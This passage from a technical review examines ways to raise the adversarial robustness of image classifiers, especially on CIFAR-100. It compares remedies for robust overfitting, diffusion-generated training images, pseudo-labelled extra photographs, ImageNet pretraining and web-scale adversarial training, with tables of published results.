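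Dong, Liu and Shang instead train a teacher of the same architecture and mix its prediction with the original label. They choose the combination of temperature and mixing weight that best predicts the labels of attacked images withheld from training. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's prediction got 83% of the weight.

Stronger augmentation changes the training images more than the usual small shifts and mirroring. Cutout blanks out a patch, mixup blends two whole pictures, and CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another. Rice and colleagues found that neither cutout nor mixup beat early stopping on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix works well with weight averaging. CutMix keeps robust accuracy steady after the learning rate falls, so the average combines versions of the model that are equally good but make different mistakes. In one run, three such versions were tested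 on 10,000 images, and each made about 888 errors that the other two did not.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The CutMix rows add another targeted attack to AutoAttack, and the networks in them use weight averaging both with and without CutMix:

| Remedy | Network | Best, without | Best, with | Final, without | Final, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in 120 directions | PreActResNet-18 | 22.83% | 23.89% | 18.12% | 23.83% |
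| Teacher's soft labels, fixed settings | PreActResNet-18 | 24.79% | 25.77% | 19.75% | 23.58% |
| Teacher's soft labels, tuned settings | PreActResNet-18 | 24.79% | 26.36% | 19.75% | 26.24% |
| Temporal ensembling, with TRADES | ResNet-18 | 24.61% | 25.27% | 23.40% | 24.55% |
| CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | – | – |
| CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | – | – |

The best scores rise by 0.7 to 2.6 points. CutMix raised scores somewhat more on CIFAR-10, by about 3 points for both networks, and by 2 points for a WRN-28-10 on TinyImageNet. Without temporal ensembling, robustness under TRADES declines by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the TRADES penalty already uses the network's own clean prediction as a soft label.

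### What remains without the decline

The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, and it can shrink without much benefit. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, Wu, Xia and Wang's PreActResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of attacked training images and 43% of attacked test images, a gap of 41 points. At the best checkpoint, its robust accuracy was only about 60% on training images and about 53% on test images, judging the test figure by Rice and colleagues' network of the same type, so the gap was about 7 points.

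Early stopping thus removes about 34 points of the 41-point gap between training and test accuracy, but 24 of those come from lower accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy rises by only about 10 points and remains about 31 points below the 84% that the network can reach on the training images after enough training.

The network's capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images but did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. A larger network might still help with far more training images.

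Preventing the decline also leaves the difference between the two CIFAR datasets almost unchanged. These are the AutoAttack results of Dong, Liu and Shang:

| Checkpoint | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, ordinary labels | 41.42% | 19.75% | 21.7 points |
| Best, ordinary labels | 47.35% | 24.79% | 22.6 points |
| Final, tuned soft labels | 48.80% | 26.24% | 22.6 points |

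With the tuned soft labels, neither network loses more than 0.3 points late in training. AutoAttack still overturns 56 of every 100 correct answers on CIFAR-100, compared with 42 on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting therefore can't explain why the best CIFAR-100 scores are so much lower.

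## How much do generated images help when real examples are few?

Generated images have raised robust accuracy more than any of the remedies for overfitting. On CIFAR-100 they work well even though the generator learns from only 500 photographs per class. On TinyImageNet, which also has 500 images per class, they added less than two points until researchers used a generator trained on all of ImageNet.

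### The recipe

Wang and colleagues set out the recipe that most later work follows. On the CIFAR datasets it has five steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the training set. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in 20 or so steps. The model here is class-conditional, meaning that it also receives a label and learns what pictures with that label look like.
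2. Generate five million images, with equal numbers for each class. The requested class serves as the label.
3. Let an ordinary, non-robust WRN-28-10 classify the images, and keep the 20% in each class that it scores highest. This leaves one million images, or 100,000 per class for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 per class for CIFAR-100. Larger sets skip this step and keep every image.
4. Fill each training batch with 30% real and 70% generated images, or 20% and 80% for the larger sets.
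5. Train the robust network with TRADES at β = 5, and average its weights.

Each epoch still has 50,000 images, so at the 30% ratio it contains 15,000 photographs and 35,000 generated images. Training takes no longer than before, apart from the time to generate the images, but the network trains on each photograph only 30% as often.

The filter in the third step is less reliable on CIFAR-100 because the network that scores the images classifies only 80% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 96% for CIFAR-10. The filter also tends to keep easy images, whereas Ghosh and colleagues got good results by keeping mainly images close to a decision boundary. Wang and colleagues did not test how much the filter contributes.

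### Why images from the same photographs can help

A generator trained only on the training set gets all its information about the classes from that set. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) argue that its images can still help if they are varied and don't duplicate the training set. A generated image can lie farther from the training photographs than shifted or mirrored copies, which stay close to the originals. Adversarial training then teaches the network to give the same answer throughout the box around the generated image too.

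They tested the idea with very poor images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training photographs and drew 100,000 images from it. The images were varied but extremely blurry. Even so, replacing 20% of each batch with them raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Robust accuracy fell when the generated images made up more than half of the batch.

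Gowal and colleagues also worked out idealised conditions under which a network of unlimited size would become as robust as if it had trained on real images. In their version of the recipe, an ordinary classifier labels the generated images. The conditions are:

- The classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that is an adversarial example for that classifier.
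- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

Ordinary classifiers nearly meet the first condition on CIFAR-10 but fall far short of it on CIFAR-100. Generating images by class removes the need for a separate classifier to label them, but the generator then has to learn the difference between a maple and an oak from only 500 photographs of each.

Generated images probably help the robust network use more of the information already in the real photographs. Ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs recognise nearly all the test images, so the photographs contain enough information, but adversarial training on them alone uses it poorly.

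### How many generated images are enough?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images on CIFAR-10 while keeping a WRN-28-10, 400 epochs and the 30% ratio:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
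| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The late decline disappears at about 500,000 images. The first million images add 9 points, and the next 49 million add only 1.2. But 400 epochs at this ratio use 14 million generated images, so the network was never trained on most of the largest set. Longer training makes better use of a large set. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

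On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report WRN-28-10 results for only two amounts of generated images, 1 million and 50 million. Training with the larger set also used four times as many epochs and a larger batch. Together, these changes added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, compared with 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

Certified training gives a cleaner comparison. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used Wang and colleagues' images to train networks with guaranteed robustness. They left out the filter, so their sets differ only in size. The table gives certified accuracy for four methods, the first two with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the others with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The gains compare the best result with generated images to the result without them, at what appears to be each method's usual training length:

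| Method | CIFAR-10 gain | CIFAR-100 gain | CIFAR-100, no generated images | CIFAR-100, 1 million | CIFAR-100, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 2.7 points | 1.1 points | 9.36% | 10.45% | 10.47% |
| SortNet, without dropout | 4.3 points | 8.1 points | 9.20% | 17.28% | 17.25% |
| LOT | 3.1 points | 3.6 points | 32.92% | 36.50% | 36.22% |
| GloroNet | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 36.41% | 38.54% | 38.90% |

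Three of the four methods gained more from generated images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. SortNet's 8-point gain overstates the benefit, because its starting score comes from a version without dropout, a safeguard against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, removing dropout made SortNet worse when it trained without generated images and slightly better when it trained with them. Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 10 million changed no CIFAR-100 result by more than 0.4 points.

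Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images help most when a network's training accuracy is far above its test accuracy. This would explain why a dataset with few images per class can gain at least as much as a larger one. Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on growing sets of generated CIFAR-10 images and found that the gains eventually fade unless the network grows too.

### Image quality and what FID misses

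To vary the quality of the images, Wang and colleagues changed the number of noise-removal steps. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with one million images from each setting:

| Generator | Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
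| Unconditional | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Better images clearly help, but even with the worst ones the network did better than the 54.4% it reached without any. The last two rows use a generator that doesn't receive labels, so an ordinary classifier labelled its images afterwards. With 20 steps, this generator has a better FID than the class-conditional one with 10 steps, yet it leads to lower robust accuracy. The gap of 0.36 points is small, but five repeated runs of the 63.35% setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12. So label accuracy probably matters, as well as image realism.

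On CIFAR-100, the evidence on image quality comes from replacing an older diffusion model with a newer one, which added about 4 points. Nobody seems to have varied the quality of images from a single CIFAR-100 generator and measured the effect on robustness.

FID has a weakness that matters most when photographs are few. Wang and colleagues calculate it by comparing generated images with the training images, so a generator that copied its training photographs would get an almost perfect score even though its images would add nothing new to the training set.

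*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that diffusion models memorise their training images when they have too few of them, and that larger models need more images to avoid this. On CIFAR-10, with five model sizes and up to 50,000 training images, FID peaked just after memorisation ended, then fell as the training set grew further. Some models that still memorised their training images therefore had a better (lower) FID than models that had slightly more images and no longer memorised them.

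*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also casts doubt on FID. It measured how well robustness learned on one million images from each of several CIFAR-10 generators carried over to real photographs. FID did not rank the generators correctly, but another score did. That score is based on how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones when an attacker perturbs both.

### The TinyImageNet comparison

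On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared a generator trained on the dataset's own images with one trained on all of ImageNet. All the networks are WRN-28-10s, and the first and third results come from Gowal and colleagues:

| Generator | Real images in each batch | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
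| Newer model, trained on TinyImageNet | 40% | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Older model, trained on ImageNet | 30% | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| Newer model, trained on ImageNet | 20% | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Each generator supplied one million images, or 5,000 per class. The newer model added 1.8 points of robust accuracy when trained on TinyImageNet and 9.7 when trained on ImageNet. The older model trained on ImageNet also did better than the newer one trained on TinyImageNet, but the classifier using its images trained for twice as long.

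Much of the larger gain comes from higher accuracy on clean images. In the network trained without generated images, 42% of correct answers stay correct under attack. If that share had not changed, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have added 5.7 of the 9.7 points.

A likely explanation is that scarce data limit the generator as well as the classifier. TinyImageNet's classes are a subset of ImageNet's, so the ImageNet generator was trained on up to 1,300 photographs of each class instead of 500. It was also trained on photographs of 800 other classes, from which it could learn about fur, leaves, lighting and backgrounds. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra photographs per class or the extra classes mattered more.

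The differences in training are probably too small to explain the result. The two networks that used the newer diffusion model were trained on different shares of real images, but on CIFAR-10, changing that share from 30% to 20% changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The gain of 1.8 points is less certain because its baseline comes from another group.

Differences between the generators could matter more. Wang and colleagues trained the TinyImageNet generator themselves but used a pretrained ImageNet model from the method's developers. They give no FID for the TinyImageNet generator, so it may have been poor. Some TinyImageNet test photographs may also have been in the ImageNet generator's training data, because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues don't mention checking for this.

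Results on CIFAR-100 are the best evidence that 500 photographs per class may sometimes be enough to train a useful generator. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with one million images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-100. It scored 5 to 7 points higher than the WRN-28-10s that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without generated images, though some of that gain may come from other differences in training.

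The TinyImageNet generator was trained on the same number of photographs per class and twice as many in total, yet it helped much less. Its images have four times as many pixels, which makes them harder to model, and it had to learn twice as many classes. Whether a generator has enough photographs therefore seems to depend on the images as well as the number per class.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

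Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 to see how far more images, better images and larger networks could raise robust accuracy. The WideResNets had 6 to 316 million weights and trained on 5 to 100 million generated images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so runs with more images also trained for longer.

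Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The exponents β and ε are fitted constants, not the TRADES weight β or the perturbation budget ε. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor on the loss that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. A worse FID raises this floor and makes the second term smaller, so additional images from a poor generator reduce the loss by less.

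A second fitted line converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

For a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights, 100 million images and an FID of 1.82, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.57. Their sum of 0.74 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70.5%. The formula then predicts these gains:

- Doubling the size of the network adds 0.7 points.
- Doubling the number of images adds 1.2 points.
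- A perfect generator, with an FID of zero, adds 3.8 points.

With unlimited weights and images, the loss falls to a floor that depends on the images' FID. At an FID of zero, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the study's estimate for people on the same benchmark. At an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, the maximum accuracy is about 84%.

Getting close to the higher ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy needs roughly 10^30 operations even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. According to the formula, that much computation would be best used to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images. Their record network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about 700 million times fewer.

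The formula was useful within the tested range. It implied that earlier networks were too large for the number of images used to train them. A WRN-82-8, with less than a third as many weights as the WRN-70-16, then reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger network with the same training compute. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any real photographs.

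The plateau is much less certain because it lies far outside that range. A different formula fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both accuracy ceilings assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues well below the lowest loss observed. Every network was a WideResNet, so another architecture could have a different floor.

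No equivalent formula seems to exist for CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-10 formula can't be used instead. Changing its FID from 1.82 to CIFAR-100's 2.09 lowers the predicted accuracy of the WRN-70-16 by only 0.4 points, but the measured gap between the datasets is 28 points. Either the floor and the other constants must be very different for CIFAR-100, or FID must miss most of its generator's shortcomings. Finding out which explanation is right would require new training runs on CIFAR-100 with several generators.

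### Transformers and longer training

Vision transformers depend even more on generated images than WideResNets do. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it scored 56.9% when trained on real photographs alone, 73.8% with 90% generated images, and 73.6% with generated images alone. They did not use early stopping, which would have raised the score for real photographs alone.

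Their recipe otherwise stays close to that of Wang and colleagues and uses the same 50 million images. The main change is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The transformer reached 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a newer optimizer called Lion, but only 75% with the usual one. Lion hardly changed the results of a WRN-28-10, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain the transformer's lead.

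The larger transformer, ViT-L/2, has 302 million weights, against 85 million for ViT-B/2. These are the AutoAttack results:

| Network | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 42.74% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% | – |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 72.17% | – |
| ViT-L/2 | 6,000 | – | 44.07% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network added 0.9 points at the same training length, and training it five times as long added another 2.8 points. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the longest run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

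On CIFAR-100, the larger network and three times as many epochs together added only 1.3 points. The shorter run doesn't seem to fully explain why this gain was smaller than on CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of training length, ViT-L/2 would have reached about 74.1% after 6,000 epochs, 2.8 points above the smaller transformer.

Some of the remaining difference may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues report tests of β, label smoothing and the mixture only for CIFAR-10. The 50 million generated images may also contain less new information when they are based on 500 photographs per class, so that a network stops improving sooner. Training a ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 and 10,000 epochs would show whether its accuracy levels off earlier than on CIFAR-10.

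### Using the diffusion model's own features

A diffusion model can also help to train the classifier directly. To remove noise from a picture, it has to compute features that describe what the picture shows, and Huang and colleagues use these features as a second training target. For each image, their method takes these steps:

1. PGD attacks the image x to produce x′, and the classifier computes its features for x′.
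2. The program adds a little noise to the unattacked image and passes it, with its label, through the diffusion model that made the generated images. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed.
3. A small additional network converts the classifier's features into the same form as the diffusion model's features.
4. The classifier and the small network update their weights to reduce the loss

L_TRADES − λ · cos(converted features of x′, diffusion features of x)

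The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, so the second term rewards the classifier for matching its features for the attacked image to the diffusion model's features for the original. The researchers set λ to 1.2. The method adds about 4% to training time on the CIFAR datasets, and the classifier runs alone at test time.

The benefit of diffusion features doesn't seem to come just from training on noisy images. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a WRN-28-10 scored 64.1% on CIFAR-10 with diffusion features as targets, 63.35% with no target features, and 62.6% with target features from an ordinary classifier trained on equally noisy images.

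These are the CIFAR-100 results, with one million generated images:

| Network | Clean, without alignment | Clean, with alignment | Robust, without alignment | Robust, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 68.34% | 69.85% | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| ViT-B/2 | 68.53% | 69.95% | 36.52% | 37.43% |

Accuracy on unmodified images rises by about 1.5 points for both networks, and robust accuracy rises roughly in proportion, so the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack stays at 52% to 54%. The gain for the WRN-28-10 may be slightly overstated, because Huang and colleagues chose λ using that network on CIFAR-100.

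More generated images and longer training help much more than alignment does. The same type of transformer scored 42.74% in Wu and colleagues' experiments with 50 million images, 6 points more than Huang and colleagues' version without alignment. Huang and colleagues did not test alignment on CIFAR-100 with that many images. The diffusion model was also trained on the same 500 photographs per class, so its features can't add information about a class that those photographs lack.

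## Can real data from elsewhere make up for missing examples?

Photographs from outside the training set make up for some of the missing examples. Adding them raised robust accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on CIFAR-10. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 5 points higher on CIFAR-100 than a larger network without that pretraining. On ImageNet, adversarial training on web-scale data has reached 71% robust accuracy, against perturbations half the size usually allowed on CIFAR. Nobody seems to have published an AutoAttack score for such a network on CIFAR-100.

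### Extra photographs from Tiny Images

Both CIFAR datasets are labelled selections from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 web pictures, so the rest of that collection is an obvious place to look for more. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WRN-70-16 with and without such pictures. The table compares their results with those of later networks of the same architecture that used generated images:

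| Extra images | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| Real, from Tiny Images | 65.87% | 36.88% |
| 1 million generated, older diffusion model | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| 1 million generated, newer diffusion model | 65.5% | 38.7% |

The real photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.9% to 69.2%, and the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack rose from 49% to 53%. Gowal and colleagues chose their training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on CIFAR-100, which may have reduced the gain on CIFAR-100.

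Real photographs no longer give the best results. The top six entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard all use 50 million generated images, and the network trained with Tiny Images ranks seventh.

One limit on using real photographs is how many suitable ones exist. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to score the pictures in the collection and kept the highest-scoring ones for each class. A WRN-28-10 reached 57.3% with 200,000 of these pictures, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The drop from 59.1% to 58.9% is within the variation between training runs, so the second 500,000 pictures had no measurable effect, probably because they fit the classes less well. For CIFAR-100, the same collection has to supply pictures for ten times as many classes.

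### How unlabelled images get their labels

The extra pictures have no reliable labels, so a classifier has to provide them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their version robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust network on the labelled images.
2. Let it classify the unlabelled images, and treat its answers as their labels. These are pseudo-labels.
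3. Train a new network on both sets with an adversarial loss, in this case TRADES.

This works because an ordinary network is accurate on unmodified images even though any attack fools it. The second network learns to classify the extra images from the first network's labels and to resist small changes from the attacks used in training. With 500,000 extra images, a WRN-28-10 scored 62.5% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest PGD attack Carmon and colleagues tried, and 59.5% under AutoAttack. Skipping the attacks in the third step produced a network with 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness.

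With ten classes, pseudo-labels are almost as good as true ones. Carmon and colleagues compared the two on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images to start from, or 400 per class, adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled ones.

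Carmon and colleagues also tried keeping only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels. With the 500,000 extra pictures, the network was more robust to PGD attacks than one trained on just the 50,000 labelled images. Eight hundred labels per class is close to CIFAR-100's 500, so a shortage of labels may matter less than a shortage of pictures. But the experiment slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the classifier that selected the extra pictures had trained on the full set of labels.

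### Do pseudo-labels get worse with more classes?

Pseudo-labels are almost certainly wrong more often for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. If an ordinary WRN-28-10 were as accurate on the extra pictures as on the test images, about one pseudo-label in 25 would be wrong for CIFAR-10 and one in five for CIFAR-100. Keeping only the highest-scoring pictures should lower both error rates.

The two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues, whose classifier averages label times image over the examples, gives a rough estimate of how many more images a learner needs when some pseudo-labels are wrong. If a share p of the pseudo-labels is correct, images with correct labels add the class template to the average and images with wrong labels subtract it, so the signal shrinks to 2p − 1 times its full size. Wrong labels leave the noise about the same. Since the noise is inversely proportional to the square root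 of the number of images, the learner needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many images to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio. That is 1.2 times as many at 96% pseudo-label accuracy and 2.6 times as many at 81%.

(This treats the labelling errors as random, and with 100 classes a wrong label does not simply point the opposite way, so the figures are only illustrative.)

Irrelevant images do similar harm. If only half of the extra images belong to any of the classes, the signal halves and the learner needs four times as many images in total, including twice as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues prove a result of this form, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments the extra images still helped noticeably when half of them were random. Their main proof requires pseudo-labels to be right only about 58% of the time, provided there are enough images.

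Wrong labels also affect only the clean part of the TRADES loss, so a maple image pseudo-labeled "oak" still trains the network to give a stable answer.

Nobody seems to have repeated the SVHN comparison with 100 classes, so the evidence for harm on CIFAR-100 is indirect. Adding real photographs with pseudo-labels helped less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Adding images from the newer diffusion model, which need no pseudo-labels, helped about the same amount on both datasets. Inaccurate pseudo-labels would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how well the added images match the two datasets.

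### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

Another way to use outside data is to train on a different task first. In adversarial pretraining, a network learns to classify adversarially perturbed examples from a large dataset. Researchers then replace its last layer with one for the new classes and fine-tune the network by continuing adversarial training on the small dataset. The large dataset needs labels, but they don't have to match the new classes.

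Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, did this with XCiT, a type of vision transformer. They pretrained on ImageNet pictures of 224×224 pixels and fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR pictures of 32×32, both with a budget of 8/255. To handle the small pictures, they changed the first layers so that these shrink the image less. The table gives AutoAttack results, with the WRN-70-16 that used no outside data for comparison:

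| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| WRN-28-10 (2019) | Shrunken ImageNet | 87.11% | 54.92% | 59.23% | 28.42% |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 90.06% | 56.14% | 67.34% | 32.19% |
| XCiT-M12 | ImageNet | 91.30% | 57.27% | 69.21% | 34.21% |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet | 91.73% | 57.58% | 70.76% | 35.08% |

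The largest XCiT, with fewer than half as many weights as the WRN-70-16, beats it by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by 5.1 on CIFAR-100. Because the architectures differ, the 5.1 points don't isolate the effect of pretraining. But both comparisons use the same two architectures, so the larger gap on CIFAR-100 suggests that pretraining on ImageNet helps more when the target dataset has few images per class.

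On CIFAR-100, the whole advantage comes from classifying more unattacked images correctly. For both networks, about 49% to 50% of correct answers remain correct under attack.

Transformers depend heavily on pretraining. On CIFAR-10, an XCiT-S12 reached 56.1% with pretraining, 39.5% without it, and 47.9% with generated images instead. Debenedetti and colleagues don't report this comparison for CIFAR-100.

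Robustness gains on ImageNet carry over only partly to other datasets. An improved training recipe, which mainly drops strong augmentation, raised the XCiT-S12's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points at 4/255. But networks pretrained with the original and improved recipes at 8/255 differed by just 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning.

Newer work often starts from CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a maple", so it can handle classes for which it has no labelled examples. Researchers make it robust by fine-tuning it on attacked images, often from ImageNet, and then test it on other datasets. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that a large model can overfit the fine-tuning dataset and lose its ability to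 generalise. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains a model from scratch and attacks the images throughout pretraining, which takes more compute.

The scores from this line of work are hard to compare with those on RobustBench. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), for example, uses AutoAttack with only two loss functions instead of the full set of four attacks. It also reports that attacks are much weaker in 16-bit arithmetic, which some earlier work used, than in 32-bit. No result from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a large pretrained model, full AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

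### Small datasets with larger pictures

Debenedetti and colleagues also fine-tuned on two small datasets of larger photographs, again at 8/255. Caltech-101 has 101 kinds of object, most with around 50 pictures. Oxford Flowers has 102 flower species, with ten training photographs of each in its standard split.

| Pretrained network | Caltech-101 clean | Caltech-101 robust | Oxford Flowers clean | Oxford Flowers robust |
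|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.38% | 34.49% | 74.51% | 32.75% |
| XCiT-S12 | 87.59% | 61.74% | 82.86% | 47.91% |

The same XCiT-S12 scores 32.19% on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy is 16 points higher on Oxford Flowers, which has almost the same number of classes, and those classes are closely related. If the fine-tuning used the standard split, Flowers also has only a fiftieth as many training images per class. So none of these difficulties (many classes, similar classes and few training images) is enough to keep a pretrained network's robust accuracy near 30% when the images are large.

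The photographs may explain part of the difference. A flower usually fills the frame, and species often differ in colour, which an attacker can hardly change when limited to shifting each pixel value by 8 out of 255. Images of 32×32 pixels lack much of the detail that separates similar classes, even before any attack.

Pretraining does not remove the need for attacks during fine-tuning. XCiT-S12 networks fine-tuned without attacks scored 17.1% on Caltech-101 and 5.7% on Oxford Flowers.

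### A thousand classes on ImageNet

The best robust networks score higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Before web-scale training, the record robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 60%, compared with 42.66% on CIFAR-100. The number of classes alone therefore doesn't determine the score.

The comparison isn't direct, however. ImageNet's budget is half as large (including in recent studies such as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026)), and most of its classes have more than twice as many training photographs. Its pictures, at 224×224 pixels, also have 49 times as many colour values as 32×32 pictures, which gives the attacker more values to change and the classifier more evidence to use.

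The effect of the number of classes therefore can't be measured from these scores. They do show that a model can reach 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 with a thousand classes, so larger pictures, more examples and a smaller perturbation budget can outweigh any penalty for having many classes.

Results from Debenedetti and colleagues allow a closer comparison, although they did not design it as one. They tried several architectures on 100 random ImageNet classes before moving to all 1,000, with the same budget of 4/255. These are the results for two small transformers with a standard training recipe:

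| Network | 100 classes, clean | 100 classes, robust | 1,000 classes, clean | 1,000 classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 62.5% | 33.3% | 66.3% | 32.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | 85.1% | 54.8% | 71.7% | 28.7% |

The 100-class scores come from AutoAttack's first attack alone. On larger XCiTs, running all of its attacks lowered accuracy by about another 2 points, so DeiT-S was probably slightly more robust with 1,000 classes than with 100. XCiT-S12 was much less robust with 1,000 classes. Its standard recipe worked badly on the full dataset, but even the improved recipe reached only 41.8% there, 13 points below the 100-class score.

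The results probably differ because adding classes also adds images. The 100-class subset has roughly 128,000 photographs, and DeiT-S may need more than that to learn general features, so the extra images made up for the extra classes. XCiT-S12 already did well on the subset and had less to gain. Like XCiT-S12, the certified networks in the experiment by Hu and colleagues lost accuracy as the number of classes grew.

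### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion web images with captions. Their method is called AdvXL. Ten attack steps on full-sized pictures would have taken far too much computation, so they saved on both the steps and the pixels. According to the table of released models, the network trained on:

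- 5.12 billion samples at 84×84 pixels, which have about a seventh as many pixels as pictures at 224×224
- 38.4 million samples at 224×224, as many as 30 passes through ImageNet
- 6.4 million samples at 336×336, as many as five passes

The attacks used only two or three steps. The largest network, the vision transformer ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, beating the previous ℓ∞ robustness record by 11.4 points. AutoAttack caused errors on only about 15 of every 100 images the network had classified correctly.

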